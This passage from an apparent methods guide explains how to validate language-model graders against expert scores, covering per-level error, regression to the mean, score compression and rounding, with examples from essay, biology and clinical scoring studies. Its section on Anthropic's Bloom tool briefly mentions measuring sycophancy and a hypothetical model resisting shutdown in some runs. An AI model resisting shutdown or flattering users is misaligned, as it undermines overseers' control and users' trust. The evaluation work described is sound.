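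A developer can also use the model to find out why agreement is poor. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha between the human and automated graders was below zero. The researchers used the fitted model to simulate new scores, removed each grader's average severity or leniency, and calculated alpha again. It rose substantially, which showed that most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity that a developer could correct. If alpha had stayed low, it would have meant that the graders disagreed about which replies were good. The model can also estimate each expert's severity when several experts have each scored only some of the cases, so a developer can still use all the scores together.

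All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show what the method can detect but not how often real graders have these faults. The method also detects only the patterns the developer includes in the model. In the basic model, a grader's severity is a single shift along the hidden scale. Grader B from the ten-reply example is too lenient with the worst replies and too severe with the best by the same amount, so its estimated shift would be zero. To find the problem, the developer would have to give B its own cutpoints or compare its scores with the experts' level by level.

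## Checking low, middle and high cases separately

A grader can misjudge intermediate cases badly while its overall agreement figures stay high. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four instructors and GPT-4o score ten handwritten physics exam answers with a 20-point checklist. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of all five raters was 0.92. It was still 0.92 after the researchers added a full-mark student answer to GPT-4o's prompt as an example, but on the few mid-level answers it fell from 0.80 to 0.11. With the example, GPT-4o gave an average of 6.0 to an answer that the instructors gave 14.5, and 15.8 to one that they gave 6.8.

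Four of the five raters were human, so the overall ICC mostly reflected how well the instructors agreed with one another. These results are for the model's default randomness setting. At lower settings the overall ICC fell to about 0.80, but a developer still could not have told from it which answers were the problem.

### Reading the table by row and by column

The table of expert scores against grader scores, which the developer should report anyway, also shows where a grader goes wrong. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) gives such a table for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test. Trained raters' scores placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The grader was a version of Gemma 3 that Gayed had trained on 480 other essays.

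| Expert band | Grader: low | Grader: medium | Grader: high | Total | Correct, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 | 57.6% |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 | 84.9% |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 | 73.0% |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 | |
| Correct, by column | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.9% | | 77.8% overall |

Each row shows how the grader rated essays that belong in a given band. By this measure, it was most accurate on medium essays and least accurate on low essays, 42% of which it rated medium.

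Each column shows how much to trust a given grader score. Of the essays the grader called medium, 76.7% were medium, 15.6% were high and 7.7% were low. A company that acts on new replies needs the columns because it will have the grader's score but no expert score.

If the developer sampled cases by the grader's score, the row percentages need weights but the column percentages don't, because every case in a column had the same chance of selection.

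The middle row also looks good partly because the grader called 60% of all essays medium. A grader that called everything medium would get 100% in that row. A correction like the one in kappa adjusts for this. It takes the row's accuracy, subtracts the share of all essays that the grader put in that band, and divides the result by one minus that share. This gives 0.54 for low essays, 0.62 for medium and 0.61 for high. Medium is no longer clearly the easiest band, but it is no harder than the others.

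Grouping scores into three bands can also hide errors. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, so a 2.5 for an essay that deserves a 3.5 counts as correct. A developer with scores from 1 to 6 should keep all six levels in the table and merge levels only where there are too few cases.

For each expert level, the developer then calculates the number of cases, the bias, the MAE and the share of cases on the wrong side of the threshold. Correlations, QWK and the ICC work poorly within a level because they fall when the cases are alike. In an earlier round with ten other answers, Tang and colleagues found an ICC among the instructors of 0.92 for seven very good or very bad answers and 0.28 for three mid-level ones. Much of that difference probably came from comparing three answers of similar quality. The instructors' scores varied most on a poor answer, with a standard deviation of 2.6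 points, compared with 2.1 and 1.7 points on the two answers that the paper describes as mid-range.

MAE also needs a baseline at each level. On a 1-to-6 scale, a grader that picks scores at random has an average error of 2.5 on replies that deserve a 1 but only 1.5 on replies that deserve a 3, because no score is more than 3 points away from a 3. An MAE of 1.0 is therefore worse at level 3 than at level 1. The best baseline is a second expert's error at the same level.

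### When the expert's error looks like the grader's

Sorting cases by a single expert's score can create a false pattern of bias, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 replies all deserve a 3, and an expert gives a 2 to 20 of them, a 3 to 60 and a 4 to 20. A grader that gives every reply a 3 is always right, but the sorted results will still show a bias of +1 at level 2 and −1 at level 4, as if the grader scored bad replies too high and good ones too low.

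Sunkavalli found the same pattern in the Portuguese essays. On the 1,000-point scale, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so nobody could tell how much of these gaps came from the graders and how much from errors in the human scores.

Two trained raters had scored the English essays, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and measured the graders' error against the second rater's. The second rater's mistakes are unrelated to the sorting, so they do not produce the false pattern. In the example of the 100 replies, a second expert's scores would average 3 in every group, and the apparent bias would disappear.

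On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 graders still became more severe as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern reversed. A developer whose cases have at least two independent expert scores can run the same check, then swap the two experts' roles and average the results.

### How Anthropic validated the grader in Bloom

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy or resistance to being shut down. Language models invent scenarios and play them out with the model under test. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

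To validate the grader in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and drawn from across the range of scores. They compared their scores with those of 11 graders (12, according to the appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined their prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which they think probably helped both. Three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to tell whether the grader is reliable on any particular behaviour.

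The researchers then sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10) bands. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high bands. In a few cases, the model scored a transcript low and people scored it high, or the reverse. The researchers found no systematic error in these disagreements and attributed them to causes such as very technical transcripts and different interpretations of borderline behaviour.

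Gupta and colleagues argue that the extremes matter most, because they often use a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. But the threshold of 7 is on the border between the medium and high bands. Giving a 10 to a transcript that deserves a 7 doesn't affect the elicitation rate, whereas giving it a 6 does. Good agreement at the extremes is therefore enough only if few transcripts fall near 7.

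Suppose a grader gives a 7 to every transcript that deserves a 6 and makes no other mistakes. If 3 of one model's 100 transcripts deserve a 6 and 30 of another model's 100 do, their elicitation rates will be 3 and 30 percentage points too high, and the difference between the rates will be off by 27 points.

One of Bloom's automatic summaries gives a rough idea of how common intermediate transcripts are. For a model prompted to show a behaviour called contextual optimism, the grader scored 60% of transcripts from 1 to 3 and 24% from 7 to 9, leaving at most 16% in the medium band. Most transcripts were clear, but 16 percentage points is large compared with the elicitation rate of 24%. Other behaviours may have more or fewer intermediate cases, so a developer who relies on Bloom's argument should count the transcripts that score 6 or 7 and have experts check those first.

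Better agreement in the outer bands also doesn't prove that those transcripts are easier to grade. Suppose the expert scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and at every level the grader is one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time, except where that would take it off the scale. It will put 7% of low transcripts, 13% of medium ones and 5% of high ones in the wrong band. The medium band has the highest error rate only because it has two borders. Calculating the MAE for each score avoids this problem.

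### Variation in the grader and variation in the tested model

To measure how much a grader's scores for the same case vary between runs, the developer has the grader score each case *R* times and calculates

*s* = √(Σ(*g*ᵣ − *ḡ*)²/(*R* − 1)),

where *g*ᵣ is the score on run *r* and *ḡ* is the case's average. The developer averages *s*² over the cases at each expert level and takes the square root. Tiwari divides by *R* instead of *R* − 1, which with three runs makes the variation look about 18% smaller.

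Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test by having graders score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, and the variation increased with the transcript's average score rather than peaking in the middle.

In a separate test, each of 50 scenarios was run five times, producing five different transcripts per scenario. The scores varied most for scenarios with mid-range averages. This variation mainly reflects the tested model's behaviour, which small differences in the conversation can change. For example, if a model resists shutdown in two runs out of five, its transcripts might score 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10. The scenario's average would be 4.6, even though every transcript is easy to grade.

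The pattern is also partly due to arithmetic. A scenario can average close to 1 only if nearly all its scores are close to 1. On a 1-to-10 scale, the standard deviation of scores that average *m* is at most √((*m* − 1)(10 − *m*)), which is 4.5 for an average of 5.5 but only 2.1 for an average of 1.5.

Scoring each transcript only once mixes variation in the tested model's behaviour with variation in the grader's scores, and the two need different remedies. If the model's behaviour varies, the developer should run each scenario more times. If the grader's scores vary, the developer should average several scores for each transcript or choose a more consistent grader.

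*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used graders from five model families to score emotional-support conversations. Differences between graders were about 15 times as large as differences between two runs of the same grader, and the correlation between the two was only 0.05. Graders disagreed most at mid-range scores, which the paper attributes to quality there being open to debate. Part of that peak may come from averaging, since a conversation that gets a 2 from one grader and a 9 from another has a mid-range average. Sorting cases by expert score instead of the graders' own average avoids this problem.

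### Graders and students' partial knowledge

The most detailed evidence on error by level comes from school biology. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used two questions about why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. An expert marked ten elements of each answer as present or absent, so an answer could earn 0 to 10 points. The test set contained 152 students' answers to both questions.

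The researchers compared this expert's marks with those of a second expert, three general language models and a smaller model trained on 669 students' answers to each question. The general models received instructions and ten marked examples for each element. They judged every element three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The table shows the average number of elements, out of ten, that each rater marked differently from the first expert.

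| Question and rater | 0 points | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: second expert | 0 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Smoking: trained model | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Smoking: Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Smoking: GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 2.25 | 2.96 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| Smoking: GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.43 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
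| Anaemia: second expert | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia: trained model | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Anaemia: Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.57 | 5.14 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 2.70 | 2.18 |
| Anaemia: GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Anaemia: GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.62 | 2.78 | 1.82 | 0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were both nearly perfect on complete answers but got two to three elements wrong on answers worth 4 or 6 points. The newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o. More examples helped; on smoking answers worth 5 points, GPT-4o got 3.5 elements wrong with two examples and 2.4 with ten.

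There were three exceptions. The second expert showed no clear weakness in the middle. On the anaemia question, the trained model made almost as many mistakes on perfect answers as on those worth 6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best general model on the smoking question but by far the worst on the anaemia question, where it did worst on answers worth 0 points. Every mistake on such an answer adds an undeserved point, so Claude gave these answers an average of 5.6 points, compared with 7.8 for perfect answers. The researchers had written the prompts for GPT-4o, which may have contributed, but the two questions shared a rubric and differed mainly in topic. A developer who had tested Claude only on the smoking question would have missed the problem.

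At least some of the extra errors in the middle occur because the same element is harder to judge when the rest of the answer is partly right. If GPT-5.2's chance of misjudging each element depended only on whether that element was present, the average number of errors at any level could not exceed the sum of the averages at 0 and 10 points, which is 1.19 for the smoking question. Answers worth 6 points averaged 2.96 errors, so differences in difficulty between elements can't explain all of them.

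The study covers only two similar questions, with an average of about 14 answers per question at each level. The first expert wrote the rubric, and the second had worked with her on earlier answers and reviewed the rubric with her again before grading. Two experts without that shared history would probably agree less, perhaps especially on middle-level answers.

The error in the total score can be smaller than the number of wrong elements, because a missed point and an undeserved one cancel out. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) found signs of this when six models graded 92 student software diagrams on a 40-point rubric. Most models agreed more closely with teaching assistants on the total than on single criteria.

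### Which way the errors go

Graders are often too generous with incomplete work. *RefGrader* (2025) had a model grade competition proofs from 0 to 7. The model tended to overscore proofs that deserved 0 to 4, mostly by a small margin. According to the paper, the grader would have looked good if it had been tested only on separating correct proofs from the rest.

*VeriWeb* (2025) compared a grader's scores with people's scores on 50 answers from AI systems, using a scale from 0 to 10. The grader and the people agreed very well on poor and good answers, but the grader gave lower scores than people did to middling answers. The overall Pearson correlation of 0.92 did not reveal this difference.

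A grader can also give a middle score to a clear case it has misjudged. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), graders rating search results rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score but often called it marginally or moderately relevant. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 17 small open-weight models that labelled students' science answers. On the hardest answers, the models increasingly labelled correct, contradictory or irrelevant answers "partially correct". They also often marked hard, partially correct answers as correct.

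The researchers defined an answer's difficulty by how many of the models got it wrong, so accuracy had to fall as difficulty rose. But that definition doesn't explain why so many errors ended up under one label. A developer who plans to send only the grader's middle scores to a person should therefore check the middle column for clear cases that would waste the reviewer's time, and the middle row for intermediate cases that the reviewer would never see.

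### Why intermediate cases can be harder

When a reply meets some criteria but not others, such as one that is accurate but incomplete, the weights of the criteria decide its score. The weights hardly matter for a very good reply, which does well on every criterion, or a useless one, which does well on none. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a solution in which a student had substituted a wrong value. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human marker both identified the error, but Gemini treated it as a minor slip and gave 4 out of 5, with credit for the later steps, while the human gave 1 because the mistake invalidated what followed. Across the study, graders made almost no errors on perfect solutions, which contain no mistakes to weigh.

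**Rubrics describe the ends of the scale better than the middle.** The first rubric in the study by Tang and colleagues scored each skill as "Mastery", "Growing", "Attempted" or "No Attempt". Most people can recognise the first and last, but the border between "Growing" and "Attempted" is vague. When the researchers replaced the rubric with a checklist of specific steps, the instructors' ICC on mid-level answers was 0.89, compared with 0.28 under the rubric. The two figures come from different and very small sets of answers, so they are only weak evidence that the checklist caused the improvement.

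**Experts differ more.** Disagreement among experts limits how well any grader can match them. It can also make a grader look better than it is, as with the reply scored 1, 1, 6 and 6. On one contested answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar-exam essays, three examiners scored the reasoning 1, 7 and 8, for a mean of 5.3. Three graders gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which looks almost perfect against that mean. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found more broadly that, where people disagree, comparing graders with a pooled human label often makes the graders seem as good as people or better. The paper compares graders with a human baseline separately for cases with different amounts of human disagreement.

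Expert disagreement can't explain every weakness that model-based graders show on middle cases. In the biology study, the second expert had little trouble with the answers that the GPT models misjudged.

Cong and colleagues found that answers tended to be harder to grade the further they were in meaning from the reference answer or from other students' answers. Partly right answers may often be like this, since students can be partly right in many ways. The correlations were modest, at 0.3 or less for most features, so no single feature will reliably pick out the difficult cases.

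**A grader can score a middling reply too high or too low.** It can only err upward on a reply that deserves the lowest score, and only downward on one that deserves the highest. Gayed's grader put 721 medium essays in a higher band and 268 in a lower one, and the direction of the error was related to the writer's first language. Within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. It put 92% of the medium essays by Japanese speakers in the right band, but only 64% of those by German speakers. Some of the differences between language groups may reflect real differences in quality within the band.

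To find out which of these causes applies, the developer can read the intermediate cases the grader got wrong alongside the experts' written reasons and record one cause for each. If most errors come from a vague border between two levels, the rubric needs revision. If experts accept both scores, the grader may not have made a mistake.

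## How compressed scores hide differences that matter

A grader that gives nearly every reply a middle score can look accurate on intermediate replies. But it scores weak replies too high and strong ones too low, so its scores cover a narrower range than the experts' scores. This score compression is easy to miss because the errors at the two ends can cancel, leaving the bias near zero, and the MAE stays low if most replies belong near the middle.

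### Measuring compression

The simplest measure of compression is the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by the standard deviation of the experts' scores, *s*_g/*s*ₑ. A ratio of 0.6 means the grader's scores are 60% as spread out as the experts'.

The developer should also calculate the slope of the straight line that best predicts the grader's score from the expert score:

*b* = Σ(*e* − *ē*)(*g* − *ḡ*)/Σ(*e* − *ē*)² = *r* × *s*_g/*s*ₑ,

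where *r* is the Pearson correlation. With a slope of 0.5, the grader's score rises by half a point on average when the expert score rises by a whole point. In the earlier ten-reply example, Grader B never gave a 1 or a 5. Its ratio is 0.89/1.41 = 0.63 and its slope is 0.60.

The ratio and slope together distinguish compression from inaccuracy. A grader that picks scores at random can have a ratio of 1 and a slope of 0, because its scores are as spread out as the experts' but unrelated to quality. If the ratio and slope are both about 0.5, the grader follows the experts closely on a narrower scale. In the grant study by Thelwall and colleagues, the best model's ratio in one funding round was 0.29/0.82 = 0.35. With a correlation of roughly 0.26, its slope would be about 0.09, so its scores were both compressed and weakly related to the experts' scores.

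A single slope can also miss compression that affects only part of the scale. A grader that matches the experts up to 4 and then gives a 4 to everything better has a fairly high slope, but its scores don't distinguish good replies from excellent ones. The developer should also plot the grader's average score for each expert score.

### What happens when compressed scores are rounded

Suppose that on the 1-to-6 support scale, a grader's score before rounding is exactly

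*g* = 1.75 + 0.5 × *e*,

and that the grader reports the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The expert score *e* is the mean of several experts' scores, so it can include fractions.

| Expert score | Grader's score before rounding | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to just under 1.5 | 2.25 to just under 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 to just under 3.5 | 2.5 to just under 3.5 | 3 |
| 3.5 to just under 5.5 | 3.5 to just under 4.5 | 4 |
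| 5.5 to 6 | 4.5 to 4.75 | 5 |

The grader gives a 4 to every reply that the experts score from 3.5 up to 5.5. A reply that the experts score 3.6 falls below the company's passing threshold of 4, and one that they score 4.4 passes. The grader gives both a 4, so nobody can use the reported scores to tell them apart.

In general, two replies are certain to get different scores only if their expert scores differ by at least the step between reported scores divided by the slope. Here that is 1/0.5 = 2 expert points. Reporting scores in tenths would reduce that gap to 0.2 points, provided that the grader's decimals carry real information. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) derives the same relationship for a 1-to-10 scale.

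### Thresholds, gaps and progress

The effect of compression on pass/fail decisions depends on the threshold. The example grader agrees with the experts at 3.5, is too lenient below that point and too severe above it. The company's threshold of 4 is close to 3.5, so the grader's only wrong decisions are to pass replies with expert scores from 3.5 to 4. With a threshold of 5, it would fail every reply that experts scored from 5 to 5.5, and with a threshold of 3, it would pass every reply they scored 1.5 or higher, including many that miss the customer's problem. The grader is therefore too strict at a high threshold and too lenient at a low one, even though its bias is zero whenever the average expert score is 3.5.

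With the unrounded scores, the company could just move its threshold. An expert score of 4 corresponds to a grader score of 3.75, and a 5 corresponds to 4.25. Rounded scores allow only three thresholds, equivalent to expert scores of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5.

Compression also shrinks the gap between two systems. If the experts give one assistant an average of 3.2 and another 4.4, the grader's unrounded averages are 3.35 and 3.95. A company willing to pay double for a full point of improvement sees a gap of only 0.6 points and turns down an assistant that the experts rated 1.2 points higher.

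Rounding can distort the gap further when each assistant's replies vary little in quality. If one assistant's replies all deserve a 3.6 and another's all deserve a 5.4, the two assistants tie because every reply gets a 4. But if the replies deserve a 3.4 and a 3.6, the assistants end up a full point apart. When each assistant's replies vary widely in quality, most of the rounding errors cancel in the average, but the gap is still only half its proper size.

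The same thing happens when a developer tracks one assistant over time. Suppose four successive versions produce replies at about 3.6, 4.2, 4.8 and 5.4. The grader gives all four a 4, so the developer may conclude that progress has stopped. The next version reaches 5.6 and gets a 5, although it improved less than any version before it. A developer who promises an average of 5.5 will never reach it on this grader's scale, however good the assistant becomes.

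### Why a ranking can survive compression

Without rounding or noise, linear compression preserves the order of the scores, just as a constant bias does. It also shrinks the gap between two systems by the same factor as the spread of the scores. A company that only wants a ranking therefore need not worry about linear compression in itself.

But real scores contain noise, which does not necessarily shrink along with the range. Suppose each of the grader's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without compression, the grader would put two replies that are one expert point apart in the wrong order about 8% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the replies are only half a point apart on the grader's scale, and the grader would get the order wrong about 24% of the time.

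Noise also makes comparisons between systems more expensive. Let *V* be the variance of the deserved scores within each system, σ the standard deviation of the grader's noise, *b* the slope and Δ the true difference between the systems' averages. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

*n* = 15.7 × (*V* + σ²/*b*²)/Δ²

replies. Dividing σ² by *b*² converts the noise to the expert scale. With *V* = 1, σ = 0.5 and a true difference of 0.3 points, a grader with a slope of 1 needs about 220 replies from each system. A slope of 0.5 raises this to 350, and a slope of 0.25 to 870.

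Noise can be worse on one part of the scale than on another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang et al., 2026) studied emotional-support conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.40 between the graders' scores from 0 to 10 and the participants' ratings. Agreement was weakest for low-scoring conversations. The paper advises treating a ranking of two models as inconclusive if both score between 2 and 6, unless further runs confirm it. That advice is based on only 64 conversations, so the boundaries are rough.

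### Compression in 1,000 student essays

In the largest direct test, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models each score the same 1,000 essays with the official rubric and the same prompt. They drew the essays at random from ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 that human raters had scored from 1 to 6.

All 18 models compressed the scale. Together, 97% of their scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The median model's scores were 0.62 times as spread out as the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Only ten essays had a human score of 6, but the pattern also holds for the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to just 3% of these, or about two essays, so a school that used such a model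 to find its best writers would miss nearly all of them.

The usual summary statistics did not reveal this compression. Kimi-K2.6 had a bias of −0.01, yet it compressed its scores like the other models. The models' scores were within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of essays, which is easy when most essays deserve a 2, 3 or 4. QWK was low, between 0.27 and 0.60, but it doesn't show why. Rangel and Davalos point out that a grader that adds a point to every score can have a similar QWK to one that pulls every score towards the middle, but subtracting a constant fixes only the first.

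Choosing a larger or newer model did not solve the compression problem, which appeared in every model family and at every size from 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Combining models did not help either. The median score of the three best models had a QWK of 0.594, slightly below the best model's 0.604. Averaging scores cancels some of their noise but leaves them compressed, because the average has a slope equal to the mean of the individual models' slopes.

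Some of the difference may come from what the human raters rewarded. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. Longer essays may be better, or the raters may have given credit for length that the rubric doesn't mention. If they did, the models' range is narrower partly because the models gave less of that credit. Either way, a company that wants to match its experts has to address the difference, and Rangel and Davalos show that a small set of human scores can remove much of it.

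It is uncertain whether the strongest current models compress scores as much. The researchers used four proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, only as a reference, so these models scored just the first 50 essays. Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.75, about the same as the agreement an earlier study reported between human raters. But its 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 0.85, and a typical sample of 50 contains only three or four essays with a human score of 5 or 6, which is too few to measure how a model scores essays at the top of the scale.

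### How noisy expert scores imitate compression

A slope below 1 does not prove that a grader compresses its scores, because errors in the expert scores also lower the slope. This happens through the same regression to the mean that creates false patterns when a developer sorts cases by one expert's score.

Suppose each expert score is the score a reply deserves plus a random error that has nothing to do with the deserved score or the grader. Then

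expected slope = true slope × reliability of the expert scores,

where the true slope is the one the developer would find with error-free expert scores. Reliability is the variance of the deserved scores divided by the variance of the expert scores. The formula holds because the slope is a covariance divided by the variance of the expert scores. Random errors increase that variance but leave the covariance unchanged on average.

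A perfect grader therefore has an expected slope equal to the reliability. On data like those in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the slope would be about 0.57 against one annotator and 0.80 against the panel's average. Label errors lower the ratio of standard deviations less, because a perfect grader's ratio is the square root of the reliability, or 0.75 and 0.89 here.

Reliability also depends on which cases the developer chooses. Suppose the experts' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the deserved scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, as in a set that covers the whole scale, the reliability is 1.96/(1.96 + 0.25) = 0.89. In a set of only borderline replies, the deserved scores might have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reliability falls to 0.50. If the developer calculated the slope from the borderline replies alone, even a perfect grader would appear strongly compressed,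 so the slope should come from cases across the whole scale, even when the borderline ones matter most.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the compression in the student essay scores is real. The models' average score rose from 2.15 to 4.00 as the human score went from 1 to 6, or 0.37 points per human point. Agreement between human raters in the earlier study was a QWK of 0.745. If the reliability of the human scores is about the same, a perfect grader's slope would be about 0.75, and the models' true slope is roughly 0.37/0.745 = 0.50. Label noise would then account for less than half of the shortfall from a slope of 1.

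Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) faced the same problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compares several kinds of grader. Part of the study used essays by English learners from the ELLIPSE collection. Two trained raters had scored six traits of each essay, such as grammar and cohesion, from 1 to 5. The main comparison covered five graders, made up of three language models and Jev questioned in two ways. Jev is a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

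Over 1,548 scores, the slopes of these five ranged from 0.29 for Jev, questioned in one of the two ways, to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers predicted one trained rater's score from the other's, the slope was 0.50. Comparing these slopes makes the graders look closer to a human rater than they are, because the graders' slopes are against the average of the two raters, rounded to a whole level, and an average is less noisy than a single rating. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a grader as noisy as one rater would have a slope above 0.50 against that average.

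The formula gives an estimate of how far the true slopes are above the raw slopes. If the two raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the slope of 0.50 is also the reliability of one rating. The reliability of an average of two ratings is then 2 × 0.50/(1 + 0.50) = 0.67. Dividing the raw slopes by 0.67 gives true slopes of about 0.43 to 0.66. Rounding the labels would change these estimates somewhat, because nearly half of the averages fell halfway between two levels. The graders still clearly compressed the scale, but less than the raw slopes suggest.

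The five graders were also harsher than the human raters. Of the raters' labels, 36% were level 4 or 5, while no grader gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. When the researchers added one level to every grader's scores, the best grader matched the label 60% of the time and the worst 47%, compared with 51% for a trained rater. Adding a constant doesn't change the slope, except where scores are capped at the top of the scale. A grader can therefore do well on exact agreement after this correction and still understate the difference between weak and strong essays.

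Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, was less severe, and the correction of adding a level reduced its exact agreement with the labels. When the model was asked one way, 10.7% of its scores were at level 4 or 5, and the correction lowered agreement from 47.1% to 45.6%. When it was asked the other way, agreement fell from 51.0% to 41.3%. Like Jev's scores, though, the Decider's were further below the labels on strong essays than on weak ones.

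### A check with two independent raters

If two people have scored every case, a developer can test for compression without estimating reliability. Sunkavalli did this in the audit of essay graders whose pass/fail errors were described earlier.

In the audit, 12 graders from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam. Eleven of the graders also scored 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four sets. Every grader scored each of its essays three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, but added the compression check later as an exploratory analysis.

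The main result was that the graders differed widely in severity. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. On the English sets, the gap between the most lenient and most severe graders was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 graders with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the graders as among the raters.

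A constant correction would remove these differences if each grader were equally severe on good and bad essays. The two-rater check described earlier tests this on the English essays. Its result for each grader is a slope, which shows how the grader's error, measured against the second rater, changes with the first rater's score. If the two raters' errors are independent, the expected slope is

(true slope − 1) × reliability of the first rater's scores.

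The result is 0 for a perfect grader, however unreliable the raters are. A negative result means the grader compresses the differences between weak and strong essays, and a positive one means it exaggerates them.

| English essay set | Result for the 11 graders | Median slope | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | All compressed | −0.72 points | 5 points |
| Set 2 | No compression | Not stated | Not stated |
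| Set 7 | All compressed | −3.28 points | 12 points |
| Set 8 | Differences exaggerated | +2.04 points | 25 points |

As a control, Sunkavalli treated the first rater as another grader. Noise alone should make the rater's slope positive, because a rater's highest-scored essays include some that the rater overrated. The slope was positive on sets 1 and 7, so noise cannot explain the graders' negative slopes on those sets.

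Compression therefore depended on more than the model. The pattern reversed on set 8, which consists of long narratives, but the sets also differed in topic and scale, and the audit can't show which of these differences mattered. The prompt may also have affected compression. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed how the graders ranked by severity, and a limit of 100 tokens per answer kept the models from reasoning before scoring.

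Scores on subjective criteria may be especially prone to compression. Mukherjee and colleagues found four signs of failure on such criteria, including compression, but they report much closer agreement with people on how well an answer met its task's requirements. A developer who has tested a grader for compression on one criterion should repeat the test on the others.

### Clock drawings and a screening threshold

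Compressed scores can affect decisions in medical screening. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. They also trained several image models on drawings that people had scored.

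GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best trained image model, at 91%. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Some of this was unavoidable, because errors at either end of the scale can only go towards the middle. The trained model, which is a fair baseline, scored 26% of all drawings too close to the middle, compared with 34% for GPT-5. Their slopes differed by only 0.05.

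Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a general reluctance to give extreme scores, but one of their results suggests that GPT-5 could not tell drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5. It gave a 5 to 26 of the first group and only 22 of the second, whereas a reluctant grader would still give its few 5s to the best drawings. GPT-5 may have missed small flaws, or the human scorers may have separated 4s from 5s in a way that the rubric did not describe. The trained image model had an advantage here because it could learn that distinction from thousands of examples. The cause matters in practice because stretching the scores can correct reluctance but cannot recover a difference that the grader never detected.

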